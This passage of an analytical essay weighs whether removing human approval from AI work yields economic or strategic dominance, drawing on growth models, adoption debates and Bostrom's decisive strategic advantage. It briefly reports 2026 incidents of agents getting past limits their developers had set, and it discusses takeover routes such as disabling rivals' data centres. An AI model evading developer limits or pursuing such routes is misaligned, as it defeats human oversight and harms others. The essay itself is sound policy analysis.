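Companies can also reorganise production so that they no longer need the slow task. An online shop, for example, has no till and so needs no cashier. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways to do an old task, such as tilling a field with a satellite-guided tractor instead of an ox, but they keep the list of tasks fixed. Reorganising can also replace one weak link with another, since the online shop needs warehouses and delivery drivers.

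If the last tasks are automated quickly, rivals who keep humans in the loop benefit too, because they can buy the same robots and copy the same methods. The side that took humans out of the loop benefits more only where human approval was the slow task.

### Slow adoption and the most aggressive adopters

Both models leave open how quickly organisations would start to use such AI. Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on his work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, distinguish four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, early use of those products, and the slow adaptation of organisations around them. He argues that each stage has its own speed limit, so the effects take decades even if the inventions come quickly.

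Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason is safety. A widely sold hospital program for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people and organisations to keep control of advanced AI without any technical breakthrough.

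AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that these examples come from the most cautious institutions, while the most aggressive adopters set the pace. In one survey it cites, 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having adopted it. The group, which forecasts that AI will start to improve itself within two to ten years, thinks the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and use their own latest models immediately.

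The survey shows that AI tools can spread fast, but not that human approval is disappearing. A doctor who asks ChatGPT about a treatment plan still decides what to prescribe. The argument about aggressive adopters is stronger, because just one of them can put pressure on everyone else. It is strongest for AI research, where a company needs nobody's permission, and weakest for medicine, where even the most aggressive provider needs a licence.

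*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique posted on an online forum in 2026, grants that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence for each side on control, since agents got past limits that their developers had set, but the developers were then able to stop the training.

### Faster AI research

AI research is the domain where a lead most directly becomes a general one, because better AI is useful almost everywhere. In the earlier projection, a company that skipped a two-week check in each round of research ended up with software eleven times as good as its rival's, if the feedback condition held.

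The value of such a lead depends on which economic model is closer to the truth. In Agent World, software eleven times as good could run eleven times as many agents on the same hardware. If agents already did nearly all the work, output would be about 4.7 times as high. In Jones and Tonetti's model, unlimited AI for the part of human work that doesn't involve physical labour raises output by less than a fifth, so an elevenfold improvement would raise it by even less. The company with the best AI in the world would then have perhaps a modest economic advantage.

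Apart from raising output, a government could gain power by using the same AI to plan military campaigns, break into networks or design weapons. It would still face physical limits. Better AI might design a cheaper interceptor in an afternoon, but a factory would still have to make thousands of them. And if Goldfarb and Lindsay are right that human judgment becomes more valuable in war as AI makes prediction easier, a government that took humans out of the loop would lose part of the benefit.

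The AI Futures Project expects a company with vastly superhuman AI to use it to reduce the remaining bottlenecks, for example by persuading governments to cut red tape. That could get a factory its permit a year sooner, but the concrete would take just as long to set.

### Reinvested profit

A defector could also use its profits from one domain to enter others, but this is slow unless the profits are very large. If a company earned 15% a year on everything it reinvested and an equally large rival earned 10%, the company would be 1.6 times as large as its rival after ten years and ten times as large after 52. At RAND's average gap, 5.8% against 2.0%, becoming ten times as large would take 63 years.

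Returns from many narrow advantages don't grow in proportion to the money invested. A firm that doubled its investment in stock-trading races, for example, would not double the prize. If it moved the money into hospitals or shipping, it would lack the advantage in those industries that earned it the money in trading.

Competition also shifts much of the gain to customers. If several companies can produce software at almost no cost, the price drops, as it did for computing. A company that was the only one able to do this could keep far more of the gain. Two per cent of American GDP is roughly $600 billion a year, enough to buy almost anything. But the company would have to remain the only one for years, while every competitor could see how profitable the business was.

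Profit threatens rivals most when the winner spends it on chips, because the same chips can run agents for different kinds of work, such as writing software or running a bank's back office. In Sytsma's simulations, the factors that mattered most for growth included how many agents a unit of hardware could run and what share of its income the economy spent on hardware. But rivals can buy chips too, even without profits, if investors will lend them the money. Spending profit on chips therefore leads to a general advantage mainly if the winner can also control the supply of something scarce, such as the most advanced chips or the electricity to run them.

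### Breaking an essential service

An actor can gain a lead by stopping its rivals from producing, even if it doesn't outproduce them otherwise. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to one link can do a lot of harm. His example is a bad actor who uses AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

Jones and Tonetti's formula shows how lopsided this is. With σ at 0.3, it gives the following effects when a country gets more or less of a service that accounts for 2% of GDP, roughly electricity's share in the United States, and everything else stays the same.

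| Supply of the service | Change in GDP |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | +0.9% |
| Doubled | +0.7% |
| Halved | −3% |
| Cut by 90% | −51% |
| Cut off entirely | −100% |

An attacker that cut the electricity supply by 90% would cause a loss more than 50 times as large as the gain a defender could get from unlimited electricity. The table overstates the damage, because hospitals have generators and governments can ration what is left. The damage also depends heavily on how long the cut lasts. Losing half of output for a week costs about 1% of a year's GDP, which a rich country can survive.

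To gain a general lead through cyberattacks, an attacker has to use the damage to make the victim comply. The victim must believe that the attacker can strike again and will stop if the victim gives in. Cyberattacks are poorly suited to this because using one reveals the flaw it relied on, which the victim can then start to repair, however slowly. The victim can also retaliate. A large country that attacks has power grids and banks of its own that can be hit, and it may depend on the victim's exports.

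A state could do all of this with humans in the loop, because a threat that unfolds over weeks leaves plenty of time for people to approve each step. As with other cyberattacks, autonomy matters more to a small group. But such a group might cause terrible damage and still be unable to run an economy or occupy territory.

Defenders can make this route harder by adding spare capacity and practising recovery. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, prefer such investments to restrictions on what AI companies may release, but acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to fund resilience. Jones thinks it is easy to justify spending $100 billion on AI safety, about a third of 1% of American GDP.

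### Ignoring the rules

Everyone faces limits such as the speed of light and the time a disease takes to develop, but requirements such as a licence to prescribe, an ethics committee's approval, or a Pentagon review of a new weapon limit only those who comply with them.

An actor that ignores regulations can save at most the time and money that compliance takes. If a factory takes four years to build, including one year for permits, ignoring the permits cuts the time to three years, which is 1.33 times as fast. Those three years remain even if AI does all the planning.

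Some rules, such as those on drug trials, also produce information that the actor needs. Ignoring a rule that makes a company fill in the same form twice loses no such information, so the actor only gains.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits hold back only actors who follow the rules, while others hold back everyone. They argue that AI can't learn quickly about medicine or economic policy because that requires experiments on people, which societies probably won't allow AI developers to scale up rapidly. A ruthless government could ignore that restriction, test policies on whole cities without consent, and learn sooner than its rivals. It would still have to wait for the results, since the effects of a school reform, for example, can take ten years to appear. AI Futures Project adds that AI might learn to draw more from each example, as a teenager learns to drive in a few months,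 and then need fewer experiments, which would also help actors who follow the rules.

A defector also depends on others, most of whom obey the rules. Banks may close its accounts, and chipmakers may have to stop selling to it. A large state is less vulnerable to this than a company because it can change its own laws and may make more of what it needs. But, as in drug development, a defector can break the rules and still keep humans in the loop.

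### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead in technology and other resources that would let one actor dominate the world. This is far more than a decisive advantage in one domain. It is also more than a general lead, which could leave rivals poorer but independent.

Bostrom's argument depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and on how much time separates the leading project from the next. If the change takes days, a project with a one-month lead could finish before anyone else begins, but if it takes decades, several projects would probably advance side by side.

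Of the four routes, only faster AI research could plausibly produce an advantage on that scale. The feedback would have to keep accelerating, and AI would have to take over the physical tasks as well as the mental ones, or persuade people to do them. Nobody has established that either would happen. The routes can also reinforce one another. A company briefly far ahead in AI might use it to find flaws in its rivals' data centres and shut those centres down, making its short lead permanent.

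Otherwise, rivals can catch up by dropping human approval themselves. They already have the same AI, so in many domains they would only have to change a setting and retrain some staff. Suppose an economy grew at Agent World's average rate while its rival grew at Tool World's, and the rival switched after two years. The first economy would then be about 8% larger, and the gap would stop growing. If the rival switched after five years, the lead would be 20%. Those are useful leads, but neither would let one country dominate another of similar size.

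When AI research is accelerating, the same delay leaves a rival further behind the later it comes. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, a rival one month behind has software about 15% worse than the leader's. If it doubles every 15 days, the rival's software is a quarter as good. A rival that copied the leader's methods would end the leader's advantage from autonomy, but it would still be a month behind, and that delay might be decisive.

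The side that is ahead might not make full use of such a gap. The United States, for example, was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't stop the Soviet Union from building its own. It had few weapons at first, a war would have been terrible even for the winner, and American leaders had limits on what they were willing to do. An AI system acting without human approval might not share those limits, but the people who set its goals could have given it some.

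Rivals may also decide not to copy the defector, either because a law forbids it or because they think their reviewers prevent more harm than the delay causes. If they are right about the reviewers, the defector could lose its lead through its own mistakes, without any response from them.
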